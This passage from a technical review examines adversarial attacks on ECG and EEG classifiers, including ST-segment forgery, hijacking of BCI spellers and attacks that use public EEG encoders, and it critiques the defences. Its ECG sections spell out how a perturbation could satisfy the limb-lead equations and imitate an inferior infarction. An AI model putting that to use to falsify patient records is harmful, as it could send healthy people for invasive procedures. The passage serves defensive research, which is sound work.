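When SCAR changed the network's prediction, the new prediction was myocardial infarction 90.2% of the time. If that rate holds for all successful attacks on the source network, about 74% of all recordings moved to that class. Jia and Liao had not chosen a target class, and they take this result as evidence that the search found a way to imitate an infarction.

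A simpler explanation may be that the infarction class is easy to reach. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations of photographs also push most images towards a few "dominant" labels, even though the perturbations weren't designed to target them. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which makes them easy to reach from almost anywhere. When a classifier has only a handful of diagnoses, it could easily assign most of the altered ECGs to one of them, whatever the perturbation looked like. It would help to know which diagnosis the filtered baseline produced. If that was also mostly infarction, the simpler explanation is probably right.

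A dominant class also limits the fooling rate. A perturbation that made the network classify every recording as "infarction" would change nothing for recordings already classified that way. If they made up a quarter of the test set, the fooling rate could not exceed 75%, even though the network had become useless.

### The diagnostic thresholds

Cardiology has a written standard for how far the ST segment must rise to indicate a heart attack, so we can check whether SCAR's budget is large enough to imitate one. The current version, *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* by Mills, Newby and colleagues, requires new ST elevation in at least two contiguous leads, which view neighbouring parts of the heart. Doctors measure the elevation at the J point, where the QRS complex ends and the ST segment begins.

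The standard appeared eight months after SCAR, but these thresholds had not changed. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* lists the same values from the previous edition.

| Leads and patients | SCAR's limit | ST elevation required |
|---|---|---|
| Limb leads and V1 | 0.1 mV | 0.1 mV |
| V2–V3, women | 0.2 mV | 0.15 mV |
| V2–V3, men aged 40 or over | 0.2 mV | 0.2 mV |
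| V2–V3, men under 40 | 0.2 mV | 0.25 mV |
| V4–V6 | 0.2 mV | 0.1 mV |

SCAR's limit reaches the threshold in every lead except V2 and V3 for men under 40, and in V4 to V6 it is twice the threshold. This is the case when the ST segment was perfectly flat before the attack. If it was already raised by 0.05 mV, the attacker needs to add 0.05 mV less, so the limit also reaches the threshold in V2 and V3 for men under 40.

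The attacker can double the apparent elevation by shifting the trace in both directions. Doctors judge the J point against the level of the trace just before the QRS complex. If the perturbation lowers that level by 0.1 mV and raises the J point by 0.1 mV, the apparent elevation is 0.2 mV, although no sample has moved by more than 0.1 mV. The swing takes about a tenth of a second, which is slow enough to pass SCAR's frequency limit.

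A convincing forgery also has to respect the arithmetic of the limb leads. Birnbaum, Fiol and colleagues (2020), in *A counterpoint paper*, point out that the recorder derives these leads from one another, for example by

$$\mathrm{aVR} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{I} + \mathrm{II}).$$

If an attacker raised leads I, II and aVR by 0.1 mV each, the two sides of this equation would differ by 0.2 mV, and a few lines of software could detect the mismatch. Limits on amplitude, frequency and smoothness do not rule out such a mismatch.

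But an attacker who knows the equations can satisfy them. Suppose the perturbation raises leads II and III by 0.1 mV and leaves I alone. Then aVF must also rise by 0.1 mV, while aVR and aVL must fall by 0.05 mV. These changes are all within SCAR's limits. They produce 1 mm of ST elevation in the three leads that face the underside of the heart, and a slight ST depression in aVL, which faces the opposite side. Cardiologists recognise this pattern as an inferior infarction.

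### Can one fixed wave raise everyone's ST segment?

SCAR may not produce a perturbation that imitates a heart attack, even if the budget allows one, because a universal perturbation is the same wave every time, while patients' heartbeats come at different moments and rates.

A perturbation with a bump every 800 milliseconds could line up with every ST segment of a patient whose heart beats 75 times a minute. In a patient with 60 beats a minute, the beats are 1,000 milliseconds apart, so at most one beat in four would have the bump in the right place. The others would have it on the P wave, on the T wave or between beats. Raising the whole trace wouldn't help, because the level before the QRS complex would rise as well.

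A fixed wave could raise most ST segments only if someone had first aligned the recordings by heartbeat and stretched them to the same rate. Ono's group avoided this problem by synchronising the attack with the heartbeat. Their device monitored the volunteer's heart for five seconds, measured the time between beats and spaced its injections to match.

This leaves two explanations for the 90.2%. The altered traces may contain ST elevation that meets the standard, in which case the network classified them correctly. Otherwise, the network made real errors, but SCAR hasn't imitated the signs of a heart attack. Jia and Liao could settle this by measuring the J points in the altered recordings and reporting how many recordings met the thresholds in two contiguous leads.

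### A forged record or a classifier error

If an altered recording does meet the standard, the network's answer is in one sense wrong, because the patient is still healthy. But a cardiologist who saw only the trace would make the same mistake, because the trace has been falsified. Under the definition used here, an adversarial example must keep its correct label. The altered trace is therefore a forged medical record rather than an adversarial example, since a competent reader would no longer give it its original label.

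A forged ST segment is closer in its effect on the reader to the swapped recordings that Chen and colleagues discussed. However, much of the patient's own trace survives, so checking the patient's identity against earlier recordings might not expose the forgery.

Even without an attacker, doctors see ECGs that wrongly suggest a heart attack. ST elevation also occurs in pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), several other conditions and some healthy people. *Risk score to predict false-positive ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction* uses "false-positive" for patients whose ECG meets the criteria but who turn out to have no blocked artery. Diagnosing an infarction also requires evidence of damage to the heart muscle, usually a changing level of the protein troponin in the blood.

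That blood test would eventually expose a forgery, but perhaps too late. Mills and colleagues warn that troponin can still be normal in the first few hours in about one in six patients with ST elevation. Since a blocked artery needs urgent treatment, doctors often can't wait for the result. A forged trace could therefore send a healthy person for an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Repeating the ECG on a different machine would expose the forgery sooner, because the new trace wouldn't show the forged elevation.

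How doctors read the altered traces matters most here, but Jia and Liao say very little about the cardiologists' assessment. The 90.2% figure covers only the network's diagnoses. To support the claim that SCAR deceives human readers, they would need to report how many cardiologists took part, what each one saw and whether they diagnosed the traces without knowing which were altered. Even if all the cardiologists diagnosed infarction, SCAR would be a poor example of a classifier's weakness, because the forgery would be good enough to mislead doctors too.

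Jia and Liao also suggest using SCAR's traces to teach doctors to recognise forgeries. This makes sense if the traces contain some detectable flaw, such as limb leads whose voltages don't sum as they should. Without such a flaw, doctors could learn to distrust real ST elevation.

### Using the thresholds to set a budget

The same standard can help researchers choose a budget that leaves the diagnosis alone. Let $\tau$ be the required ST elevation in a lead and $s$ the elevation already there. Because the attacker can lower the trace before the QRS complex and raise it afterwards, a budget of ε can add up to 2ε. No perturbation can reach the threshold in that lead if

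$$\varepsilon < \frac{\tau - s}{2}.$$

For a flat ST segment and a threshold of 0.1 mV, the budget must stay below 0.05 mV. But Mills and colleagues also list ST depression of 0.05 mV in two contiguous leads as a sign of poor blood supply, and by the same reasoning, this lowers the limit to 25 µV. SCAR's budget is four to eight times larger than that. Han's 10 µV budget is well below the limit, though it could still move a trace across a threshold if the trace is already within 20 µV of it.

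No single voltage threshold works for every diagnosis. A Q wave, the dip at the start of the QRS complex, may count as abnormal if its depth is at least a quarter of the height of the following peak, and an abnormal Q wave can indicate an old infarction. In a lead where that peak is only 0.08 mV, a dip of 0.02 mV could be enough, and a check based only on ST segments would miss it.

The thresholds don't apply to patients with an enlarged left ventricle or certain conduction faults. Birnbaum and colleagues add that normal ST levels in the chest leads are higher in African and Chinese men than in white men. Some traces that exceed the threshold are therefore normal for the patient, and only a reader who knows the patient can judge them.

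In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give a general reason why a simple budget can't settle all these cases. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input with the same label as the original is closer to it than any input with a different label. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, since anyone who had it could classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The ST thresholds are useful because they are a hand-written solution to a small part of the ECG task.

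### Training against SCAR

Jia and Liao also used SCAR to train networks and compared the results with ordinary adversarial training. Networks trained on PGD examples scored 90.2% for robustness against SCAR, but those trained on SCAR examples scored only 2.98% against PGD. A network trained on both kinds of examples had 71.2% accuracy on unaltered recordings.

SCAR's examples contain only slow, smooth changes, so a network trained on them stays sensitive to fast ones. The training fails against PGD because PGD can use fast changes and tailor them to each recording. This result shows that training against a narrow kind of attack gives almost no protection against a broader one.

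The success of PGD training against SCAR doesn't necessarily show that robustness carries over to new attacks. If the PGD budget was at least as large as SCAR's in every lead, PGD could in principle have produced SCAR's perturbation, as well as many more damaging ones. A network that withstands the strongest attack in a set must also withstand the weaker ones. The result would show that robustness had carried over only if the PGD budget was smaller.

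The results for the trained networks also depend on which perturbation was used to test them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli's team retrained a network on universal perturbations and then computed a new one for it, the fooling rate fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%. The network might have looked much safer if they had reused an old perturbation. A test of SCAR training therefore also needs a new search against each trained network.

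More seriously, resistance to SCAR may be undesirable. If SCAR produces genuine ST elevation, a network that still classifies the ECG as normal has become insensitive to a sign of a heart attack. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this can happen with handwritten digits. They took a network proven to be 87% accurate under any perturbation of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and altered digits by hand within that limit until people read them as different digits. The network's labels matched the people's on only 12% of these images, because the proof guaranteed that most of them would keep their original labels.

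An ECG network trained to ignore every change of 0.2 mV could also miss real infarctions, since an ST elevation of 0.1 mV is enough for a diagnosis in most leads. Resistance to SCAR should count as an improvement only if tests show that the trained network still detects real infarctions with ST elevation just above the threshold.

Jia and Liao describe the mixed training as the "optimal clinical defense", but the resulting network misdiagnosed nearly three in ten unaltered recordings. That error rate would be a serious problem in a clinic even if the network's robustness were beyond doubt. In another preprint from the same month, *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) say that adversarial training requires too much computation and propose a defence based on the shapes of the heartbeat instead.

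## EEG and general time-series classifiers

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is displayed as a stack of wavering lines, one for each electrode, and the voltages are tens of microvolts. Neurologists read these traces to diagnose epilepsy. A brain–computer interface (BCI) uses the same signal to control a device, such as a wheelchair or a typing program, and normally nobody looks at the traces.

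Imperceptibility is not a useful limit on an attack when nobody looks at the recording. The usual validity requirement, that the correct label stay the same, doesn't limit attacks on BCI recordings either, because the label is whatever the user was trying to do and no change to the recording alters that. It would allow an attacker to replace the whole recording with static, from which no classifier could recover the label. A better limit is that the altered recording must still contain enough information to recover the user's intention. One partial check is to add random noise of the same strength as the attack. If the classifier still works with the noise but fails under the attack, the attack hasn't simply obscured the signal.

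Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, altered stolen EEG recordings to fool systems that identify people by their brain signals, without knowing how those systems worked. Such a system should reject a stolen recording however much the attacker has changed it, so a limit on the size of the changes would serve no purpose. In their tests on six public datasets, the systems' vulnerability depended heavily on whether people were resting, imagining hand movements or reacting to something they saw.

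Clinicians who supervise a classifier may judge it by its explanations rather than by the trace. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers* (2026) points out that intensive care staff use a model's explanations to check its alarms, and that perturbations can distort those explanations as well as its predictions.

### Taking over a spelling device

BCI spellers let people, mainly those with severe disabilities, type without moving. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) were the first to show that small perturbations could make such a device type whatever an attacker wanted. They attacked two kinds of speller.

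In the P300 speller, the user stares at one character in a six-by-six grid while the rows and columns light up one at a time. When a row or column containing that character lights up, the user's EEG shows a small rise in voltage, the P300, about 250 to 500 milliseconds later. The computer chooses the row and column with the strongest responses. In the flicker speller, 40 characters flicker at slightly different rates, from 8 to 15.8 times a second, and the EEG oscillates at the same rate as the character the user is watching.

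Neither speller used a deep network. The attacker prepared a universal perturbation for each character from earlier recordings, but still needed to know when each trial began. All the tests used stored recordings.

Zhang and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation with the signal-to-perturbation ratio, in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{SPR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{P_v} ,$$

where $P_x$ and $P_v$ are the mean squared values of the EEG and the perturbation. At 20 dB the EEG has 100 times the power of the perturbation, or 10 times its amplitude. At 25 dB, it has about 18 times the amplitude.

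In tests on recordings from two people, the perturbations made the P300 speller output the character the attacker chose more than 90% of the time on average, with ratios above 20 dB. The user could type almost nothing correctly. Random Gaussian noise of the same energy had almost no effect. The attack also worked on recordings from eight patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes progressive paralysis.

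For the flicker speller, the researchers chose the eight people out of 35 for whom it normally worked best. With perturbations at about 25 dB, the attacker could produce any character 70% to 100% of the time for six of them. The attack was somewhat less successful for the other two.

Zhang and colleagues compared the original and altered signals by eye, both as raw traces and in the averages and scalp maps that EEG researchers normally use, and could barely see a difference. This is informal evidence about what a researcher would notice, but someone using a speller would never see these plots.

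The flicker speller's classifier also may not have made a mistake. It picks the rhythm that best matches the EEG, and the brain's response to a flickering character is only a small part of the recording. A perturbation 18 times weaker than the whole EEG could therefore be as strong as that response. If the perturbation adds the rhythm of another character, the classifier has correctly detected a rhythm that is present, just as a network might correctly detect ST elevation that an attacker had drawn on an ECG. The result of one control test fits this explanation, since a wave at a single, randomly chosen flicker rate did more harm than Gaussian noise of about the same energy.

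### From a public encoder to a private model

Many newer EEG classifiers start from a foundation model, a network that has learned general patterns from large collections of recordings. The model's developers often publish this network, called an encoder. Other groups then adapt it to their own task and may keep the adapted version private.

Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, tested whether an attacker could use the public encoder to fool the private models. Their attacker has the encoder and 20 labelled recordings per class, but never sees the private models' outputs. The attacker uses the recordings to estimate how a model built on the encoder would separate the classes, then computes perturbations against that estimate.

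The three tasks were to recognise imagined movements, emotions and epileptic seizures. The researchers rescaled each channel to a standard deviation of 1 and set the budget at 0.1, so an attack could change each value by at most a tenth of its channel's standard deviation. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, which prevents a common class from dominating the score.

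Across 36 tests with three general-purpose encoders, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 22.90 percentage points, compared with 5.93 points for an earlier attack that did not use the task. Models with an unchanged encoder and a trained final layer lost 31.78 points, while fully retrained models lost 14.02. Retraining changes some of the features that the attacker relies on. A fourth encoder, designed for imagined movement, lost the most, at 44 to 60 points.

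Gaussian noise was nearly harmless for most models, but an emotion classifier built on the LaBraM encoder fell from 86.0% to 71.2% under noise alone and to 44.9% under attack. The drop from noise was roughly a third of the drop from the attack.

The seizure results matter most for medicine. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the fully retrained models before and after the attack. Guessing would score 50%.

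| Encoder | Patients not seen in training | Patients seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 58.95% → 48.69% | 64.02% → 60.62% |
| Neuro-GPT | 68.46% → 62.86% | 85.51% → 63.40% |
| CBraMod | 58.80% → 53.16% | 81.80% → 77.37% |

On new patients, two of the three detectors were only slightly better than guessing before the attack, so they had little accuracy to lose. Only two detectors in the table started above 80%, and one lost 22 points while the other lost 4.

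The attack needs no queries, but it needs the correct label of every recording it alters. Someone tampering with stored seizure recordings might well know the labels, but an attacker targeting a live BCI would have to know what the user was thinking of doing.

In the main tests, the attacker's labelled examples also came from the same dataset as the private model's training data. To measure how much this helped, Cong and colleagues instead took the examples from one person in a different dataset of imagined movements. The attack still worked, though somewhat less well. The average loss fell from 20.06 to 16.70 points, even though the attacker had 74 examples per class instead of 20.

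### Ordinary faults and optimised attacks

Loose electrodes, dried-out electrode gel and muscle noise often corrupt EEG recordings without any attacker. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, compared such faults with PGD on EEGNet, a small network used to classify which of four movements a person was imagining. The network was trained on one recording session from each of nine people and was correct on 59.4% of trials from another session, compared with 25% for guessing.

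The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost. The number at the top of each column is the budget for PGD and the severity setting for the faults.

| Disturbance | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0 | 25.7 | 42.3 |
| Dropped channels | 15.6 | 24.5 | 28.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.7 | 16.2 | 30.9 |
| High-beta noise (roughly 20–30 Hz) | – | 25.5 | 31.9 |
| Low-gamma noise (above about 30 Hz) | – | 16.2 | 30.1 |
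| Alpha noise (about 8–12 Hz) | – | 13.8 | 28.2 |

All the faults at 0.50 did more damage than PGD at 0.25, which Bindra treats as a moderate attack. If a severity of 0.10 means losing a tenth of the channels, about two loose electrodes out of 22 did more damage than PGD at 0.10. Shifting the signal in time did very little damage, with a loss of 1.7 points at the largest shift.

The disturbances in the columns differ in size, however, and Bindra doesn't say which norm limits the PGD attack. If it is the ℓ∞ norm, Gaussian noise at 0.50 has at least four times the power of PGD at 0.25. If it is the ℓ2 norm, the total noise over a four-second trial with 22 channels is about 300 times as large as the PGD disturbance. Either way, the faults needed more energy than the attack to do similar damage.

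Random noise from faults can at worst reduce the network to guessing, which would lower its accuracy by about 34 points. A PGD attack can make it answer wrongly every time. At a budget of 1.0, the network was right on only about 3% of trials.

The title of Bindra's paper refers to a mathematical check that the network passed at every budget while its accuracy collapsed. Like Bouri and Saoud's bound for text, the check uses the network's slope to limit how far a perturbation can move the outputs, but it doesn't test whether that movement is enough to change the answer. When Bindra tested this, no trial qualified as safe at any budget above zero, so the collapse in accuracy didn't violate any guarantee about the answers.

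*Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) tested faults on a larger scale, with six EEG foundation models, EEGNet and ten datasets. It left out one model that had failed to learn most tasks, and averaged the results over eight datasets. It used no optimised attacks.

White noise at −5 dB, which has about three times the power of the EEG, lowered BrainOmni's score by 6.3 points and the other models' scores by between 11.9 and 20.1. The attack by Cong and colleagues changed every rescaled value by 0.1, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, and lowered the scores of fully retrained models by 14 points on average. The optimised perturbation therefore did similar damage with about a three-hundredth of the white noise's power. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, although two of the encoders, LaBraM and CBraMod, appear in both studies.

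At −3 dB and below, most models fell towards the same accuracy on a given task, whatever their design. Širca and colleagues conclude that the noise had overwhelmed the signal. −3 dB could therefore serve as the upper limit of a BCI perturbation budget, since failures under stronger noise are little evidence about a particular classifier.

When each electrode's channel had a 50% chance of dropping out, BrainOmni went from the best model to the worst, losing 12.8 points. This was mainly because the researchers had filled the missing channels with zeros. When they removed those channels from the input instead, the loss was only 2.4 points. A device can often detect and ignore a dead electrode, but not a faint perturbation spread over every channel.

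### ECG and EEG under the same attacks

*Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, Tiwari's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, applied the same set of attacks to ECG heartbeat classifiers and EEG seizure detectors, including FGSM, PGD and attacks restricted to particular frequencies. For both signals, perturbations between 0 and 5 Hz lowered performance most steeply. Rare classes were more vulnerable than common ones, which matters because seizures and dangerous heartbeats are usually rare.

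Tiwari found that protecting 5 to 20 Hz, the range most closely associated with the QRS complex, made the ECG models significantly more robust. But the EEG models remained highly sensitive to changes in the delta band (below about 4 Hz), even under strict limits on the attack's frequencies. This may be because many abnormal heartbeats have an unusual QRS complex, so protecting one band preserves much of the evidence, whereas a seizure can involve several rhythms at once.

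Sensitivity to slow changes isn't necessarily a flaw. In an ECG, the range from 0 to 5 Hz contains harmless baseline wander, but also much of the T wave and ST segment. In an EEG, slow waves can come from sweat or movement, but they also occur in deep sleep and after brain injury. A low-frequency attack could therefore change what a specialist would diagnose. Specialists would have to label the altered recordings to determine how many of these failures were real errors.

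How much each frequency band matters to an EEG classifier may also depend on the task. In Bindra's results, noise in the high-beta band impaired recognition of imagined movements more than noise in the other bands.

### Similarity measures for other time series

Much research on attacking time-series classifiers uses the UCR archive, a public collection that includes heartbeats, hand gestures and speech sounds. These series share no common unit like the microvolt, and there are often no professionals who read them, so researchers have proposed general measures of how well an attack is hidden.

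In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that people notice changes less when the changes are confined to part of a curve. Their attack, SFAttack, concentrates the perturbation on a shapelet, the segment that best distinguishes one class from the others. The perturbation has a tenth of the weight outside that segment. SFAttack also removes slow changes from the perturbation, which Gu and colleagues consider the easiest to see.

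With full access to the models, SFAttack succeeded 83.7% of the time on average across three UCR datasets and three kinds of classifier. Its success rate was about the same as that of the best of six other attacks, and its perturbations had an ℓ2 norm about 17.4% smaller. In one ECG test, replacing the shapelet with a random segment raised the norm from 13.25 to 15.28, so the choice of segment mattered.

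The changes are less local than described, because the chosen length setting of 0.5 appears to make the segment half of the series. Gu and colleagues used only computed measures to judge how well the perturbations were hidden (the ℓ2 norm, dynamic time warping and the amount of slow change). SFAttack was designed to reduce slow change, so its good score on that measure doesn't show that people would overlook the perturbations.

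Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, take a different approach. They argue that the smallest change isn't always the least noticeable, because it may move an input towards the visible border between two classes. Their Camouflage Coefficient instead measures whether an altered series $x'$ still resembles its original class $i$ more than the wrong class $j$:

$$C(x') = \frac{\|x' - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x' - m_j\| / d_j} .$$

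Here $m_i$ is the average of all series in class $i$, and $d_i$ is the average distance of that class's members from $m_i$. Suppose an altered normal heartbeat is 4 units from the average normal beat and 6 units from the average abnormal beat, and the typical distances are 5 for normal beats and 4 for abnormal ones. The coefficient is (4/5)/(6/4), or about 0.53. A value above 1 means that, relative to these typical distances, the altered series is closer to the wrong class than to its original class, so it is unsurprising that the classifier chooses the wrong class.

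TSFool's average coefficient on ten UCR datasets was 0.81, compared with 0.99 for PGD. Wang and colleagues also ran studies with 65 volunteers, and report that these confirmed that the coefficient captures what people notice.

Much of TSFool's advantage comes from choosing its inputs. The other attacks had to alter every test series, while TSFool altered only those that closely resembled a series the network already misclassified. When Wang and colleagues gave PGD the same selected inputs, its coefficient improved to 0.87, closing about 70% of the gap with TSFool.

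The success rates are also calculated over different sets of series. On a heartbeat dataset called ECG200, the network's clean accuracy was 74%, and three attacks compared with TSFool each had a success rate of exactly 74%. They probably fooled the network on every series it had classified correctly, with the rate calculated over all 100 test series. TSFool's 94% is calculated over 140 altered series, more than the test set contains, because TSFool makes many versions of each series it selects.

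The coefficient works best for series that start at the same point, such as single heartbeats cut from a longer recording. Averaging many 30-second ECGs whose beats come at different times would largely cancel the beats out, and the distance from that nearly flat average would carry little information about the diagnosis. Most EEG recordings have the same problem.

### Are slow changes easier or harder to see?

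Gu and colleagues remove slow changes to hide an attack, whereas the ECG researchers limit fast ones. Han's group smooths away fast changes, ECGadv's smoothness measure hardly penalises slow ones, and Jia and Liao keep their perturbation below 15 Hz.

Both sides start from the same observation, that plain attacks leave conspicuous square waves. A square wave of height $A$ is a sum of smooth waves:

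$$\frac{4A}{\pi}\left(\sin \omega t + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\omega t + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5\omega t + \dots\right).$$

The first term is the slow rise and fall, and the later terms add the sharp corners. Gu and colleagues think the shifts in level make the attack noticeable, so they remove the slow part and leave rapid oscillations. Han and colleagues instead think the sharp corners make it noticeable.

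The two rules can allow entirely different frequencies. SFAttack removes the lowest quarter of the frequencies a recording can represent. For an ECG sampled at 500 Hz, that is everything below 62.5 Hz, including the whole range that Jia and Liao allow.

Han's and ECGadv's tests on people both support smoothing adversarial perturbations to ECGs. But a fast ripple could be much harder to see in a speech sound or a noisy EEG than in the flat stretches between heartbeats, because those signals already contain many fast changes.

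Coda and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, build a perturbation mainly from frequencies already present in the data. This adapts the perturbation to each kind of signal, but it doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same, because those frequencies also carry the signal's meaning.

An attacker whose perturbation must pass through a recording device has fewer frequencies to choose from. The equipment in Ono's experiment passed only 0.5 to 50 Hz, so it would have removed nearly all of a perturbation above 62.5 Hz before the signal reached the classifier.

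## Training and testing ECG classifiers for robustness

Most attacks on ECG classifiers exploit details of the signal that a cardiologist would ignore, so defences try to make the network less dependent on them. Researchers have combined networks that rely on different features, limited how much a change in the input can alter a network's output, separated the heartbeat from its background, and trained networks more on borderline cases.

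### Networks that rely on different features

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, usually by averaging their probabilities. Ensembling alone gives limited protection, because networks trained on the same task tend to learn the same features, so an attack on one often works on the others. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, therefore trained the three networks in each ensemble to differ from each other. Each network had the same design as the one Han and colleagues attacked.

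One of their methods, decorrelation, trains the networks one after another and penalises each new one for repeating what the earlier ones learned. During training, a linear formula tries to predict the values in the new network's last hidden layer from those in an earlier network. If $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the formula predicts, the penalty is

$$-\log(1 - R^2) .$$

The penalty is 2.3 when the formula predicts 90% of the variation and only 0.1 when it predicts 10%.

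Their other method, Fourier partitioning, splits the signal by frequency. One network receives the whole ECG, and the other two each receive a different set of frequencies.

Wiedeman and Wang also wanted the ensemble to recognise when it might be wrong, so that a doctor could check those cases. They measured how much the networks disagree:

$$I = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} H(p_k) .$$

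Here $p_k$ is the list of probabilities from network $k$, and the entropy $H$ is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. If two networks give "normal" 100% and the third gives "AF" 100%, $I$ is 0.64. If all three give "normal" 67% and "AF" 33%, the average is the same, but $I$ is zero because the three lists are identical.

The table shows the ensembles' accuracy on the single-lead PhysioNet recordings. Wiedeman and Wang scaled the signals the same way Han's group did, so the budgets of 10 and 50 are very probably in microvolts.

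| Ensemble | No attack | PGD, 10 | PGD, 50 | Smoothed, 10 | Smoothed, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.82% | 66.82% | 2.81% | 68.93% | 3.28% |
| Decorrelated | 84.41% | 68.23% | 15.12% | 68.46% | 12.08% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.58% | 58.97% | 5.63% | 67.06% | 3.87% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.35% | 78.55% | 53.34% | 79.48% | 59.20% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.07% | 76.79% | 58.62% | 77.37% | 62.37% |

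Adversarial training made by far the largest difference. Decorrelation improved on it at the larger budget, but gave little protection without it.

The ordinary ensemble did surprisingly well at 10 µV. The smoothed attack succeeded on only about 18% of the recordings that the ensemble had classified correctly, whereas Han and colleagues, using the same measure, reported a 74% success rate for their smoothed attack. Wiedeman and Wang compare that 74% with the ensemble's error rate of 33.18%, but the error rate is for plain PGD and includes recordings that the ensemble misclassified without any attack.

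An ensemble is harder to fool than one network, but this attack was also weaker than the one Han's group used. It took 20 steps in total, each aimed at only one of the three networks, whereas Han's group took 20 plain steps and then 40 smoothed ones against a single network.

Results on a second dataset, a Chinese collection of 12-lead recordings in nine classes called CPSC 2018, suggest that the attack did stop too early. With signals scaled between −1 and 1 and a budget of 0.025, the ordinary ensemble's accuracy fell from 80.28% to 33.02% under plain PGD and to 29.11% under the smoothed attack. Smoothing never takes a perturbation outside PGD's budget, so a thorough PGD search would have lowered accuracy at least as much as the smoothed attack did.

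Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings much more on CPSC 2018, to 58.37%. The published accuracies of that ensemble under the plain and smoothed attacks are identical to two decimal places at all four budgets, which looks like a copying error.

Measured robustness depends heavily on which networks in an ensemble the attack targets. In an earlier preprint of the same name, Wiedeman and Wang (2022) computed the perturbations against only the first network in each ensemble. The decorrelated and partitioned ensemble kept 54.51% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 50. When they attacked all three networks for the 2024 paper, its accuracy was 5.63%.

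That ensemble still had one advantage in the later tests. Wiedeman and Wang scored each ensemble on how often it was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over different thresholds for "uncertain". Under PGD at 50, the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble scored 67.7% and the ordinary one 17.5%. The 67.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the ensemble was wrong 94% of the time and would have scored 94% by calling every answer uncertain. But it would then have scored very badly on unaltered recordings, where it actually scored 81.1%, almost the same as the ordinary one.

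Nobody has yet attacked the uncertainty score itself. The attack pushed each network away from the correct label but not towards any particular wrong one, so the networks could still disagree. An attack that pushed all three towards the same wrong label could probably make them agree, and the uncertainty score would then be low.

### Limiting how strongly a network can react

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2024) changed the structure of the network. They are not the team that created ECGadv. Their network, CASLCNet, combines two ideas.

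The first part of a convolutional network passes the signal through many learned filters, and the output of each filter is called a channel. Adversarial examples often activate channels that ordinary recordings of the same class rarely use. CASLCNet learns which channels matter for each class, makes a preliminary class prediction, and weakens the channels that don't matter for that class.

The last part of CASLCNet uses an unusual kind of unit, whose output is

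$$u = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b ,$$

where the $x_i$ are its inputs and the $w_i$ and $b$ are learned. If no input changes by more than 0.1, the output cannot change by more than 0.1, and the same is true of any number of such layers in a row. However, this limit applies only to the last part of the network. The filters before it have no such limit, so they can still turn a small change in voltage into a large change in the values that reach the last part. CASLCNet therefore can't guarantee its answer for any ECG.

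Chen, Si and colleagues also used a form of adversarial training. They report robustness scores under PGD of 91.03% on MIT-BIH, a collection of single heartbeats in five classes, and 83.01% on CPSC 2018. These scores combine accuracy with and without an attack, so they are not the same as robust accuracy.

The table gives the actual accuracies on MIT-BIH.

| Budget | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
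| PGD | 92.44% | 90.39% | 85.26% | 53.28% | 23.24% |
| Smoothed attack | 92.44% | 91.69% | 89.63% | 83.58% | 78.17% |

The paper reports a score of 91.03% and says it covers perturbation budgets up to 0.3. The published accuracies reproduce that score only if the range stops at 0.1 and the score is the square root of the product of clean accuracy and average accuracy over the range. With budgets up to 0.3, this calculation gives about 78%. The formula printed in the paper has no square root and would give about 61% over the same range.

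The results on CPSC 2018 have a more serious problem. At a budget of 0.01, PGD left accuracy unchanged at 84.89%, but MI-FGSM, another attack that repeats FGSM steps with momentum, lowered it to 61.33%. Every perturbation allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.1, so the network's robust accuracy at 0.1 can't be higher than 61.33%, although the paper reports 74.67% under PGD. Correcting this would lower the score from 83.01% to at most about 74%.

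The smoothed attack failed completely on these recordings. Accuracy rose from 84.89% without an attack to 86.44% at the largest budget. An attack that improves a classifier's accuracy is a common sign of gradient masking, and the unusual units may be causing it. The slope of a maximum is zero for every input except the largest, so the attacker learns very little about the others from the gradient. The next test should be an attack designed around these units, or one like Square Attack that uses no gradients.

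The test set almost certainly contains heartbeats from patients whose other beats were used for training. Each of the five MIT-BIH classes is split between training and test data in almost exactly the same four-to-one ratio, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had kept each patient's beats together. Beats from one person look alike, so this overlap makes the test easier. The researchers also repeated examples of rare classes in the test set, so the accuracies do not reflect how common each class is.

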